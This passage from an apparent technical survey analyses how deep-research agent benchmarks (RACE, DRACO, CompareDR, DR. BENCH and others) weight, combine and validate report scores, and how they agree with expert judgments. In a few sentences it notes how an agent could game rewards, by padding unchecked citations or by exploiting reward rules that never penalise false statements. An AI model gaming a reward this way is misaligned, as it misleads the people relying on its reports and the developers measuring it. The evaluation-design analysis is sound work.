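| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

Report A covers more and analyses it better, while Report B follows the instructions more closely and is much easier to read. The weights determine which one wins:

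| | Total, A | Total, B | RACE score, A | RACE score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's weights | 8.00 | 7.70 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Equal weights | 7.75 | 8.00 | 49.2 | 50.0 |

If the other three weights stay in the same proportion to one another, Report B takes the lead once readability counts for more than about 23% of the total. The judge can't determine from the council's request whether 15% or 25% is right.

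The reference can also change the order of the reports, because the judge scores it again beside each one and its total may vary. If the reference earned 8.0 beside Report A but only 7.6 beside Report B, Report B would score 50.3 and beat Report A, even with the judge's original weights.

Apart from its weights, RACE mildly penalizes inconsistency, because it divides each agent's score by the sum of the agent's and the reference's scores before averaging over tasks. An agent that scores 10 on one task and 4 on another has the same average raw score as an agent that scores 7 on both. Against a reference that always scores 8, however, the uneven agent averages 44.4 after the division and the steady one 46.7.

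In the published results, the weights matter much less than in this example. A plain average of the four dimension scores leaves the four deep-research agents in the same order, and Du and colleagues found that removing the weights barely changed agreement with experts. Agents that do well on one dimension usually do well on the others. Weights become important when the agents or reports being compared have opposite strengths, as Reports A and B do.

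### What the reference does to the scale

The Gemini agent that wrote the reference reports was also one of the systems tested. Its overall score was 48.88, and its four dimension scores were all between 48.5 and 49.4, as one would expect when a system's reports are compared with others it wrote in the same month. The judge was also a Gemini model. Agents that write like Gemini may therefore have had an advantage, though this doesn't prove that the ranking is biased.

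The compressed scale also affects newer results. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DR.CREDIT*, gave five newer models a search tool and a tool for reading web pages, and measured RACE scores from 44.5 to 48.8. By the formula, those scores correspond to about 80% and 95% of the reference's total. A gap of four points can therefore mean a clear difference in quality. (The five models were not running inside their makers' own research products, so the scores don't show how those products compare with Gemini's agent of 2025.)

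### Leaving the source checks out

DeepResearch Bench reports FACT results in separate columns and leaves them out of the RACE total. Adding citation accuracy to the total could change the agents' ranking. If it counted for 30% and the RACE score for 70%, Perplexity's agent would score 56.6 and overtake OpenAI's, at 56.3. The 30% is arbitrary, and citation accuracy would influence the ranking more than that weight suggests, because it varies by about 12 points among the four agents while the RACE score varies by about 9. A grader who combines measures should consider how much the scores vary as well as how they are weighted.

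Keeping the columns separate avoids this problem if readers look at both. *DeepResearchEval* also keeps factual correctness out of its quality score. Manus ranked eighth of nine systems for quality but first for the share of its statements that were correct, a difference that a single total would have hidden.

### Other rules for weights

Benchmarks differ in who sets the weights and in what happens to a report with a serious fault:

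| Benchmark | Who sets the weights | How the scores combine | Source checks in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, Du and colleagues | Language model, for each task | Weighted average, relative to a reference | No |
| ResearchRubrics | Experts, for each criterion | Weighted sum with penalties | Yes |
| *DRACO* | Experts, for each criterion | Weighted sum with penalties, never below 0 | Yes |
| CompareDR, Wu and colleagues | Researchers, once for all tasks | Weighted average | Yes |
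| *DeepResearchEval* | Language model, for each task | Weighted average | No |
| *DR. BENCH* | Researchers, once for all tasks | Multiplication | Yes, partly as a bonus |

### Sums with penalties

In ResearchRubrics, a report loses at most five points for an error, so it can make up for the error with an unrelated strength. In the bus rubric, a report loses two points for presenting the closed grant as open and gains two for setting out the costs in a readable table, although the council would hardly consider these equally important.

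A penalty also has less effect in a rubric with more positive points. An error with a weight of −5 would deduct 28% of the total in the bus rubric, which has 18 positive points, but only 6% in a rubric with 80.

*DRACO* allows much heavier penalties, and the permitted range depends on the axis:

| Axis | Heaviest penalty | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | −500 | +20 |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | −100 | +10 |
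| Presentation quality | −50 | +20 |
| Citation quality | −150 | +10 |

Medical reports face the heaviest penalties. They lose at least 50 points for harmful clinical guidance and up to 500 for a dangerous recommendation, while reports in other fields typically lose 10 to 25 points for an error. If every positive criterion in an average task had the highest weight its axis allows, the weights would add up to about 590 points. A report that met every criterion but received one 500-point penalty would then score about 15%. Real weights are often lower, and the same report would then score zero.

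Because the score has a floor at zero, a report with three dangerous recommendations scores no worse than a report with one. This makes little difference to a patient, who should use neither report, but a developer can't tell from the score whether the agent has improved.

*DRACO* also reports an unweighted pass rate, the share of criteria on which the report did the right thing. The seven systems rank in the same order by pass rate as by weighted score. In medicine, though, two versions of Perplexity's agent both passed 79.2% of the criteria, but their weighted scores were 80.5% and 73.6%. The lower-scoring version presumably failed on more serious points. Weights are most useful in fields like medicine, where some mistakes are much worse than others.

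A rule for combining scores may also become a training target. Zhu and colleagues train their agent on a weighted average of criteria that has no negative weights. Under such a rule, a false statement lowers the agent's reward only if it causes a report to miss one of the criteria.

### Fixed weights

Wu and colleagues use the same weights for every task in CompareDR: 30% for responsiveness, 30% for evidence, 20% for insight and 20% for readability. They first convert all the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings of single reports convert directly, and a statistical model turns the pairwise verdicts into each report's expected score against its rivals. They then average the scores within each dimension and apply the weights.

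Averaging the scores within each axis before combining them prevents an axis with many criteria from dominating the total. In CompareDR, responsiveness has 61% of the criteria but only 30% of the weight. *DRACO* does not give each axis a fixed share of the total, so factual accuracy, which has about half of the criteria, has a large influence on it.

Fixed weights are easy to understand and make totals comparable across tasks, but the result can still depend on small choices. ChatGPT's agent came first in CompareDR with 83.08 and Meituan's LongCat second with 82.62:

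| Weights for responsiveness, evidence, insight, readability | ChatGPT | LongCat |
|---|---|---|
| 30/30/20/20, as published | 83.1 | 82.6 |
| 30/30/25/15 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Equal, with reasoning and synthesis merged as insight | 81.4 | 81.1 |
| Equal, with reasoning and synthesis as separate dimensions | 80.0 | 81.0 |

The last two rows both weight every dimension equally, but they have different winners. LongCat is stronger on reasoning and synthesis, and splitting insight into two dimensions raises insight's share of the total score from 25% to 40%. Equal weighting can therefore favor one agent over another, depending on how the designers divided quality into dimensions. The researchers have ties to Meituan, but the weights they chose did not put its agent first.

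### Dimensions added for the task

*DeepResearchEval* varies both the dimensions and their weights by task. Four dimensions (coverage, insight, instruction-following and clarity) apply to every task, and a language model adds one to three more to suit the request. For a comparison of policies across countries, it added "Metric Utility" and "Comparative Synthesis". The model then sets weights for all the dimensions and writes one to ten weighted criteria for each.

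For the bus report, the model might add "practicality for a small town". A report would score badly on it if it recommended a charging system that only a large city could run. The four standard dimensions might miss that problem.

All nine systems scored lower on the added dimensions than on any of the standard four. The added dimensions also seem to carry about half the weight. Gemini's agent scored at least 9.0 on each standard dimension and 8.0 on the added ones, so its overall score of 8.51 is possible only if the added dimensions count for roughly half or more.

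This is a lot of influence for dimensions that a model invents for each request. These dimensions probably make the score for a single report more relevant. But an average over 100 tasks combines scores for different qualities, so a developer can't easily tell what a score of 6.7 on "task-specific" dimensions means or how to improve it.

### Multiplying the scores

*DR. BENCH* multiplies three factors:

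$$\text{Total} = 100 \times \text{quality} \times (1 - \text{drift}) \times \text{source boost}$$

Half of the quality factor comes from criteria that experts write for the task, and half from 48 general criteria for reports. Drift measures how far the report strays from its subject. Experts choose five keywords that the report should use and five that suggest a digression. Expected keywords that are missing account for 70% of drift, and digression keywords that appear account for 30%. The source boost is a bonus of up to 20% for citing pages from the experts' list of trusted links.

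These were the four best systems in 2025:

| System | Quality | 1 − drift | Source boost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.635 | 0.525 | 1.029 | 34.6 |
| Perplexity | 0.618 | 0.527 | 1.024 | 33.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.618 | 0.518 | 1.017 | 32.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.671 | 0.467 | 1.015 | 32.1 |

(The totals differ slightly from the product of the averages, because the benchmark multiplies the factors for each task before averaging.)

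Kimi-K2 had the highest quality score of all 13 systems but came fourth overall. Its quality score was about 6% higher than Qwen's, but its score for focus (staying on the subject) was 11% lower. A plain average of quality and focus would also put it behind Qwen and Perplexity, so multiplying the scores is not the main reason it ranked lower overall.

The keyword measure is more questionable than the multiplication. A report loses points if it uses an expected keyword fewer than a set number of times, which puts short reports at a disadvantage. Kimi-K2 used about 2,100 tokens per task and Qwen about 9,300. Keywords listed as unwanted can also be relevant. For a question about electric vehicles, the benchmark's creators give "fuel cars" as an example of a digression, but a report on replacing diesel buses has to discuss diesel. A flawed factor distorts the result more when scores are multiplied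 than when they are averaged, because it rescales the rest of the score.

### A total that one failure can reduce to zero

In some reports, one mistake makes the rest useless. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such mistakes. Each of its 70 management-consulting tasks comes with two to four files from an invented or anonymised client. The files contain traps, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text. In one task, an Indian car-parts maker asks whether to enter the European market. A spreadsheet note limits the company to exports, and an agent that overlooks it recommends entering when the right answer is no.

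The grading has two layers. The first is a set of yes/no checks, about 15 per task, on whether the report contains particular correct results. For the second, a former consultant scores the report from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

- data integrity, or whether facts and citations are accurate
- analytical rigor, or whether the reasoning is sound and deep enough
- relevance and focus, or whether the report answers the question without filler
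- execution precision, or whether the agent did the requested calculations correctly
- format and deliverability, or whether a client could use the document as it is

With *V* for the percentage of checks passed and $\bar{r}$ for the average of the five expert scores, the total is:

$$\text{Total} = 0.5\,V + 0.5 \times \frac{\bar{r}}{3} \times 100$$

In the strict version, which the researchers use for their main results, the total is zero if any of the five scores is zero. They also record whether a report is acceptable, which requires no zeros, an average expert score of at least 2.5 and at least 80% of checks passed.

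Three invented reports that each pass 90% of the checks show how these rules work:

| Expert scores | Average | Total without the zero rule | Strict total | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.4 | 85 | 0 | No |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2.6 | 88 | 88 | Yes |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 78 | 78 | No |

Raising the score on one criterion from 0 to 1 moves the strict total from 0 to 88 and turns a rejected report into an acceptable one. The result therefore depends heavily on one expert's choice between 0 and 1. A second expert reviews the scores but doesn't grade the report independently.

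Accepting the second report in the table is also worrying if its score of 1 is for data integrity. The researchers treat 2 as "adequate", so this report would pass with inadequate facts, while the third report fails despite being adequate throughout. A minimum of 2 for data integrity would prevent the second report from passing.

A report with one zero can average at most 2.4, below the required 2.5, so the zero rule has no effect on acceptance. Asthana and colleagues found no report that only the zero rule had excluded. They keep the rule as a safeguard for future cases, but it could exclude a report on its own only if they lowered the required average.

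### How the ranking and the acceptance rates diverged

The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 agent, Gemini's agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 with web search. The results differ depending on the rule:

| | OpenAI o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert score (0–3) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Checks passed | 60.2% | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Total without the zero rule | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
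| Strict total | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Reports with at least one zero | 7 of 70 | 21 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
| Acceptable reports | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

(Some passages in the paper put Claude first, but its results tables consistently have this order.)

On the strict total, o3 is almost 23 points ahead of Claude, but it produced only 11 acceptable reports, compared with nine for each of the others. A consultancy that wants the agent with the fewest disastrous reports has a good reason to choose o3. If it cares only about reports it could send to a client, it has almost no basis for choosing among the three and should expect to reject more than four in five from any of them. Gemini leads when the agents are ranked by the number of tasks on which they scored highest, with 26.3 tasks to o3's 24.8 and Claude's 18.8 after ties are shared.

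The zero rule doubled the gap between o3 and Claude, from 11 points to 23. It barely lowered o3's score because all seven of o3's reports with a zero had zeros on all five criteria. Claude's failures were more often partial. Its 29 reports had 62 zeros among them, including 22 for data integrity, and would have averaged about 28 points without the rule. Whether those points should count depends on the use, since a developer could learn from a well-structured report with invented figures, but a client would be better off without it.

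Changing the relative weights of the checks and the expert scores mattered much less. Asthana and colleagues tried several other weightings, and the three agents stayed in the same order on the strict total.

### Choosing a rule

Two hypothetical bus reports are each scored out of 100 on four dimensions. One scores 90 on three of them and 30 on source quality, and the other scores 75 on all four.

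| Rule | 90, 90, 90, 30 | 75, 75, 75, 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 75 | 75 |
| Minimum of 50 on every dimension | Fails | Passes |
| Geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) | 68 | 75 |

Averaging is right when a strength can make up for a weakness. For example, a slightly confusing order of sections matters less if the analysis is excellent. Averaging also suits a developer who is comparing two versions of an agent and wants every improvement to show in the score. Fixed weights suit comparisons across many tasks, but for a single report, the reader who will use it should set the weights, because a judge can only guess what that reader values.

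A minimum standard is right when no strength can make up for the failure. The council can't use a budget that leaves out the chargers, however well the report explains the rest. The grader should set minimums for serious failures, such as invented data or a missing mandatory item, but not for untidy formatting. Two people should grade any report close to the minimum. Publishing the pass rate next to the average score is better than replacing failed scores with zeros, which hide how close each report came to passing.

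Multiplying two scores makes sense when one determines how much of the other is worth having. If a report contains 80% of the expected facts and states 90% of those correctly, it states 72% of the expected facts correctly. Averaging the two scores would give 85%, which is too high. This method works only when the scores are real proportions, so multiplying an expert's rating of 2 out of 3 by a style rating would not give a meaningful share. When two qualities are both necessary but neither is a share of the other, a geometric mean penalises imbalance more gently than multiplication does. DRBench Pro uses one to combine breadth and depth.

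A grader can recalculate the ranking with a few other reasonable weights in minutes, whatever the rule, because the judge doesn't have to read the reports again. If the winner changes, as it does between ChatGPT and LongCat, the fair result is a tie, reported with the separate scores to show where each agent is better.

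## Finding criteria that overlap or pull against each other

A weighted total can count the same fault several times. Suppose the bus report adds up the savings wrongly, and a consultant grades it by the method of Asthana and colleagues. The error could lower the score for "data integrity", because the figure is wrong, and for "execution precision", because the calculation is wrong. The report would probably also fail one of the 15 or so yes/no checks. If both expert scores fall by one point and the report fails one check, the total falls by about 10 points out of 100, whereas each deduction alone would lower it by 3.3.

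When criteria overlap like this, reports that score well on one usually score well on the other. But scores can also correlate when the criteria have nothing in common.

### Why scores rise and fall together

Scores on two criteria may correlate because the criteria share content, as data integrity and execution precision do. Or the criteria may test different things that strong agents tend to do well, just as good students often get high marks in both history and chemistry. The judge may also form a favourable impression of the whole report and let it affect every score, which psychologists call a halo effect.

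Each cause needs a different response. If the criteria share content, the grader should rewrite them or count the shared part once. If strong agents are good at everything, both criteria should stay, because the next report may do well on only one. If the cause is a halo effect, the grader should change how the judge works.

Three tests help to tell the causes apart:

| Test | Shared content | General ability | Halo effect |
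|---|---|---|---|
| Add one fault to a copy of the report | Both scores fall if both definitions cover the fault | Only the matching score falls | Unrelated scores fall too |
| Compare only reports by the same agent | Correlation remains | Correlation weakens | Correlation remains |
| Use a separate judge for each criterion | Correlation remains | Correlation remains | Correlation weakens |

For example, a grader could make the price of a charger wrong in the bus report and leave the rest of the text unchanged. If the readability score falls, the factual error has affected the judge's rating of the writing, which is a halo effect.

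The tests are harder to interpret in practice. An agent can do well on every criterion because a task is easy, so it is best to compare several reports by the same agent on the same task. One fault can also cause another. If an agent invents the price of a battery, every later calculation that uses the price will be wrong, even if the grader has carefully separated the definitions of the criteria.

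Wu and colleagues ran part of the first test for CompareDR, using revisions that each targeted one dimension. When the target was readability, their method recognised whether the revision had helped, harmed or made no difference in 84% of cases, compared with 24% for pointwise scoring. A complete test would also check that scores on the other dimensions do not change.

### Five expert scores for consulting reports

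Asthana and colleagues tried to avoid overlap from the start. They drafted seven general criteria, with extra ones for each type of task, and an experienced consultant merged them into five that were meant to be mutually exclusive. The scores still correlated across all 210 reports, at about 0.60 on average:

| | Data integrity | Analytical rigor | Relevance and focus | Execution precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
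| Analytical rigor | 0.62 | | | |
| Relevance and focus | 0.54 | 0.58 | | |
| Execution precision | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.56 | |
| Format and deliverability | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The researchers conclude that the criteria probably measure two or three underlying factors, not five, but the table also fits a simpler reading with one main factor. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding shared patterns in scores, attributes about 68% of the variation to one component common to all five criteria. The next component explains only about 13%. It separates data integrity and execution precision (roughly, whether the numbers are right) from relevance and format (roughly, whether the client can use the document).

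The common component could come partly from a halo effect, since the same expert gave all five scores for a report. Seven of o3's reports also scored zero on all five criteria, which raises every correlation in the table.

The share of yes/no checks that a report passed correlated at 0.80 with its average expert score. The correlation was still 0.75 to 0.77 within each of the three agents' reports, so differences in quality between the agents don't seem to be the main reason for it.

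Asthana and colleagues reply that every criterion still contributes to the decision on whether a report is acceptable. Each one correlates with acceptance, from 0.34 for relevance to 0.55 for execution precision. They also found 12 reports that passed at least 80% of the checks but had exactly one expert score below 2. The low score was for execution precision in five reports, data integrity in four and format in three.

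The correlations with acceptance only weakly support this reply. Acceptance depends on the average of the five scores, so even a criterion that duplicated another would correlate with it. The 12 reports are better evidence, because they show that data integrity and execution precision can differ within a single report, even though these two criteria have the highest correlation in the table. But raising the low score would not always have been enough for acceptance. A report with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 would still fall short of the required average of 2.5 if the 1 became a 3. Neither analytical rigor nor relevance was ever the only low score, so there is no evidence here that either changed a decision by itself.

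### Are DeepResearch Bench's dimensions independent?

Du and colleagues describe comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability as "orthogonal". They may mean only that the definitions are separate, but orthogonal scores in the statistical sense would have a correlation of zero. The correlations in their 2025 results are far higher:

| Pair of dimensions | All 16 systems | Without the four deep-research agents |
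|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and insight | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Comprehensiveness and instruction-following | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Comprehensiveness and readability | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Insight and instruction-following | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Insight and readability | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Instruction-following and readability | 0.93 | 0.87 |

General ability explains part of this. The two best agents lead on all four dimensions, and the link between comprehensiveness and readability is much weaker when the deep-research agents are excluded. Among the remaining systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro with search scored higher than GPT-4o with search on comprehensiveness (34.1 to 32.0) but lower on readability (37.2 to 41.2).

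The link between comprehensiveness and insight hardly changes with newer agents and a different judge. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* lists results from September 2026 with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Among the 15 systems that scored at least as well as Gemini's 2025 agent, comprehensiveness correlates at 0.98 with insight and 0.67 with readability.

On this benchmark, the insight and comprehensiveness scores rank systems in nearly the same order, so a total that includes both effectively counts the same ranking twice.

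Breadth and depth may still be different qualities. The scores are averages over 100 tasks, so they hide individual reports that cover a lot but analyse little. LiveResearchBench, which grades the two by different methods, found agents that were much better at one than the other.

The correlations aren't enough to identify the cause either. The definitions may share content, since one of the criteria for comprehensiveness rewards "depth". There may also be a halo effect, where the score on one criterion influences the others, because the judge scores a report on every criterion at once. Grading the same reports again with a separate request for each dimension would test for a halo effect. The judge cost about $0.13 per query in 2025, so the experiment would be cheap.

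Citation accuracy, by contrast, has a correlation of −0.21 with comprehensiveness, which is close to zero for so few systems. Checking the cited pages therefore adds information that the report scores lack. This fits ClaimProbe's finding that rubric scores can stay stable while reports misattribute claims.

### Better reasoning, worse readability

CompareDR's system table of November 2026 shows two dimensions separating among the best agents:

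| System | Reasoning | Readability | Synthesis | Evidence | Responsiveness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74.83 | 72.35 | 73.74 | 86.09 | 93.07 | 83.08 |
| LongCat | 82.64 | 66.61 | 78.79 | 83.60 | 93.59 | 82.62 |
| Kimi | 70.19 | 74.52 | 67.04 | 76.55 | 90.88 | 78.86 |
| Claude | 52.03 | 45.33 | 57.61 | 69.58 | 86.74 | 66.93 |
| MiniMax | 47.33 | 57.63 | 46.19 | 60.85 | 84.41 | 64.46 |
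| GPT Researcher | 36.35 | 46.30 | 46.75 | 59.11 | 78.86 | 58.96 |
| DuMate | 35.08 | 44.05 | 37.93 | 50.24 | 82.92 | 56.06 |
| Gemini | 35.51 | 33.42 | 27.73 | 46.11 | 81.25 | 51.22 |
| Qwen | 16.05 | 12.44 | 14.22 | 39.60 | 70.18 | 38.45 |

The top three systems, LongCat, ChatGPT and Kimi, rank in that order in reasoning and in the reverse order in readability. LongCat leads ChatGPT by 7.81 points in reasoning but trails it by 5.74 in readability. Across all nine systems, however, the two scores have a correlation of 0.92, largely because these three are far ahead on both and Qwen is far behind. Someone who only wants to avoid a poor agent could use either score, but choosing among the top three requires both.

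A single contrast on 40 tasks could be luck, but the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* shows the same contrast on each of its four benchmarks, with LongCat scoring higher than ChatGPT on the analysis dimension and lower on the presentation dimension. These results are not fully independent of CompareDR, which takes its tasks from three of the same benchmarks, but they come from different criteria and more than one judge. A halo effect is unlikely to explain the contrast, since it would push both scores in the same direction.

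### Criteria that pull against each other

Two criteria can conflict within a single report even if their scores correlate across agents. A better agent may write reports that are both more complete and easier to read, but adding a chapter to one of those reports would increase its coverage and make it slower to read.

#### Coverage and brevity

LongCat's developers say their system puts evidence and coverage first, so its reports can be "lengthy, dense, or repetitive". This fits LongCat's high scores for content and lower scores for readability.

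Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that the conflict is stronger in some settings than in others. They ran seven language models with the same search tools and research procedure. Among these models, average report length has a correlation of 0.96 with coverage score. The correlation is only 0.41 across all 16 agents in DRBench Pro. Most of the other agents are commercial systems with their own search methods.

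Stronger models may both write more and choose better content, so the 0.96 doesn't mean that length alone increases coverage. The weaker link between length and coverage across all agents, along with Grok 4.5's high coverage in short reports, suggests that an agent can cover a lot in a short report if it selects well. A grader can encourage this by setting a page limit and rewarding coverage within it.

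#### Number of citations and accuracy

In Du and colleagues' results, the number of effective citations and citation accuracy are only weakly correlated (0.11). Perplexity's deep-research agent did well on both and its Sonar Reasoning Pro model did badly on both, so agents don't have to choose between citing often and citing accurately.

The two measures conflict when an agent decides whether to add a doubtful citation. Suppose the bus report has 30 citations, of which 27 support their claims. The agent adds 20 more without reading the pages carefully, and eight of them support the text. Effective citations rise from 27 to 35, while accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Rewarding only the count would encourage this, while rewarding only accuracy would encourage the agent to cite as little as possible. A benchmark could avoid both problems by setting a minimum accuracy and then checking whether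 the important claims have citations.

#### Originality and support

Systems that draw useful conclusions also tend to support their claims. Across the nine systems in CompareDR, scores for synthesis and evidence have a correlation of 0.99.

An individual conclusion can still lose points for being new. Suppose the agent writing the bus report calculates that electric buses pay for themselves only on routes where they cover more than 150 km a day. This may be the most useful sentence in the report, but it isn't on any web page. A strict citation check would mark it as uncited or unsupported, and an agent could avoid the penalty by repeating published conclusions. The grader should require sources for the inputs, such as the price of electricity, and check the calculation separately.

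#### Exact compliance and useful additions

On ResearchRubrics, LongCat scores highest of four agents for implicit requirements, at 79.52, but third for instruction following, well behind ChatGPT and Claude. An agent that adds what it thinks the user needs may be more likely to break a limit the user set, though these scores can't show that one causes the other.

In Meituan's experiments with planning, the scores for explicit and implicit requirements at first moved in opposite directions. Before the agent starts its detailed research, one model criticises the plan and another revises it. After one such cycle, the explicit score rose from 89.09 to 91.59, while the implicit score fell from 87.11 to 82.76. After a second cycle, both were above their starting values, at 90.91 and 87.99. The test used only a subset of the tasks, and the changes may be partly due to chance.

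The council's instruction to leave out hydrogen buses could conflict with making the report useful. Suppose the agent finds a new grant that pays for charging equipment only if the depot also has a hydrogen pump. Mentioning the grant would break the instruction but could save the council a lot of money. The grader should decide in advance how strict the instruction is, and might deduct points for a chapter on hydrogen but not for a one-sentence warning.

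### The same agents on different benchmarks

If different benchmarks measured the same qualities, they would rank the same agents in much the same order. For overall scores, they nearly do. These results come from the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*:

| Benchmark and score | LongCat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, overall | 55.25 | 54.95 | 53.43 | 50.21 |
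| DeepResearch Bench II, overall | 51.35 | 47.16 | 48.18 | 46.72 |
| ResearchRubrics, overall | 79.83 | 74.21 | 72.91 | 64.92 |
| DeepResearch Bench, instruction-following | 55.18 | 54.99 | 53.59 | 50.88 |
| ResearchRubrics, instruction following | 66.27 | 74.47 | 74.22 | 62.39 |

LongCat comes first and Gemini last on all three benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude change places. (Claude's total on ResearchRubrics comes from an outside source, and Meituan could not verify it task by task.)

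Scores with the same label agree less well. LongCat ranks first for instruction-following on DeepResearch Bench but third on ResearchRubrics, probably in large part because the benchmarks define it differently. DeepResearch Bench counts answering the user's questions as part of instruction-following, while ResearchRubrics puts it under explicit requirements, where LongCat also ranks first. But the two benchmarks also use different tasks and judges, and LongCat's lead on DeepResearch Bench is only 0.19 points.

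Comparing Gemini's and OpenAI's agents is one way to separate these influences, because both have scores for several combinations of judge, benchmark and date. The table shows Gemini's lead over OpenAI in points, with negative numbers where OpenAI is ahead.

| What changes | What stays the same | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 | DeepResearch Bench and the 2025 agents | +1.9 | +2.1 |
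| The agents, from 2025 to September 2026 | DeepResearch Bench and GPT-5.5 as judge | +2.1 | −4.7 |
| The benchmark, from DeepResearch Bench to DeepResearch Bench II | GPT-5.5 as judge and the older agents | +2.1 | −3.0 |
| The criterion, from analysis to information recall | DeepResearch Bench II, GPT-5.5 as judge and the older agents | +2.7 | −3.8 |

Changing the judge made almost no difference, but each of the other changes reversed the ranking. The last row best isolates the effect of the criteria, because both scores come from the same reports. Gemini's older agent scored higher on analysis, but OpenAI's included more of the facts that experts considered important.

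Changing the benchmark changes the tasks as well as the criteria. It also removes the reference reports, which came from Gemini's own agent and may have favoured it. The comparison assumes that the scores on the leaderboards are for the same versions of the two older agents, which seems likely but isn't certain.

The choice of judge can change how systems rank. When Wu and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with other judges on 20 tasks, a DeepSeek model ranked the systems exactly as GPT-5.5 had, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of only 0.40 with GPT-5.5's.

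Huang and colleagues compiled results from ten earlier benchmarks to see whether their own agreed. Two of these benchmarks are new here. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) is built on expert-level Wikipedia articles, and *Super Research* (2026) poses especially complex questions. The table shows the compiled scores that come closest to coverage:

| Benchmark and measure | OpenAI | Gemini | Perplexity |
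|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, comprehensiveness | 46.9 | 48.5 | 40.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench II, information recall | 40.0 | 34.9 | 33.1 |
| ResearchRubrics, tasks with broad subjects | 53.1 | 56.5 | 50.8 |
| *DeepResearchEval*, coverage | 8.6 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| LiveResearchBench, coverage | 85.0 | 75.8 | 65.5 |
| *Wiki Live Challenge*, breadth | 45.8 | 59.9 | 37.6 |
| *Wiki Live Challenge*, coverage of Wikipedia | 25.1 | 30.8 | 29.2 |
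| *Super Research*, coverage | 23.4 | 33.2 | 28.3 |

OpenAI's agent beats Perplexity's in six of the eight rows, and also on DRBench Pro. Huang and colleagues take such agreement as support for their benchmark, but they note the exceptions and warn that the studies used different versions, tools and definitions. They also chose which results to compile, so the count is only rough evidence.

On *Wiki Live Challenge*, OpenAI's agent leads Perplexity's by 8 points on breadth but trails it by 4 on coverage of facts from Wikipedia. Covering many aspects of a subject is evidently a different skill from including the particular facts in a reference text, though both could be called coverage.

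If an agent does well on one benchmark and badly on another, its developer can test whether the criteria are responsible by grading one set of reports with both benchmarks' criteria and a single judge. If the agent's rank is the same under both sets of criteria, the difference more likely comes from the tasks, the judges or the versions of the agents.

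## Testing the scores against human experts

When benchmarks rank the same agents differently, human experts can help settle which scores to trust. Researchers ask people to judge a sample of reports, then measure how closely the automatic scores match those judgments. The same scoring method can look almost perfect on one measure of agreement and mediocre on another.

### How to measure agreement

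Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each write a report on the town's buses and another on its swimming pool. Experts and an LLM judge score all six reports out of 10:

| Task | Experts: A | Experts: B | Experts: C | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Swimming pool | 5 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Agreement on pairs is the share of pairs in which the judge and the experts rank the same report higher. Here it is 67%, because on both tasks the judge ranks C last, as the experts do, but reverses their order of A and B.

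The correlation of system averages compares the agents' average scores across all tasks. In this example it is a perfect 1, because the judge's errors cancel out in the averages. The correlation within a task compares only reports on the same task, and researchers then average it over the tasks. Here it is 0.48.

A developer could use this judge to find the best agent overall. The council couldn't use it to choose between two reports on buses.

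Some agreement is also due to luck. If two judges each answer "yes" to 90% of criteria at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this. With *p* for the observed agreement and *e* for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p - e}{1 - e}$$

The two random judges would have a κ of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Fan and colleagues instead report the average distance between automatic and expert scores, which was 0.72 for quality on a scale from 0 to 4. This measure doesn't show whether the judge ranks reports in the right order. For example, a judge that always scored 0.72 points too high would have the same average distance but still rank every report correctly.

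### Why the choice of measure matters

Du and colleagues tested RACE, the scoring method of DeepResearch Bench, on 50 Chinese tasks. Four agents each wrote a report for every task, and three experts scored each report. They also tried several variants of RACE and had the judge score reports using a bare prompt.

| Method | Agreement on pairs | Correlation of system averages | Correlation within a task |
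|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 71.33% | 0.995 | 0.60 |
| RACE without weights | 71.11% | 0.997 | 0.59 |
| RACE with the two reports swapped | 69.56% | 0.972 | 0.57 |
| RACE with fixed criteria | 68.33% | 0.987 | 0.58 |
| RACE without a reference | 66.56% | 0.975 | 0.58 |
| Bare prompt | 58.89% | 0.989 | 0.40 |
| Experts with one another | 68.44% | – | – |

The judge's average scores for the systems correlate almost perfectly with the experts' averages, whichever method it uses. Even with the bare prompt, the correlation is 0.989, although the judge gets about four pairs in ten wrong. With only four agents and scores averaged over 50 tasks, this correlation barely distinguishes good methods from poor ones.

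The correlation within a task is a stricter test, but it leaves out the hardest cases. Du and colleagues dropped 13 of the 50 tasks because the experts' scores for them were too inconsistent.

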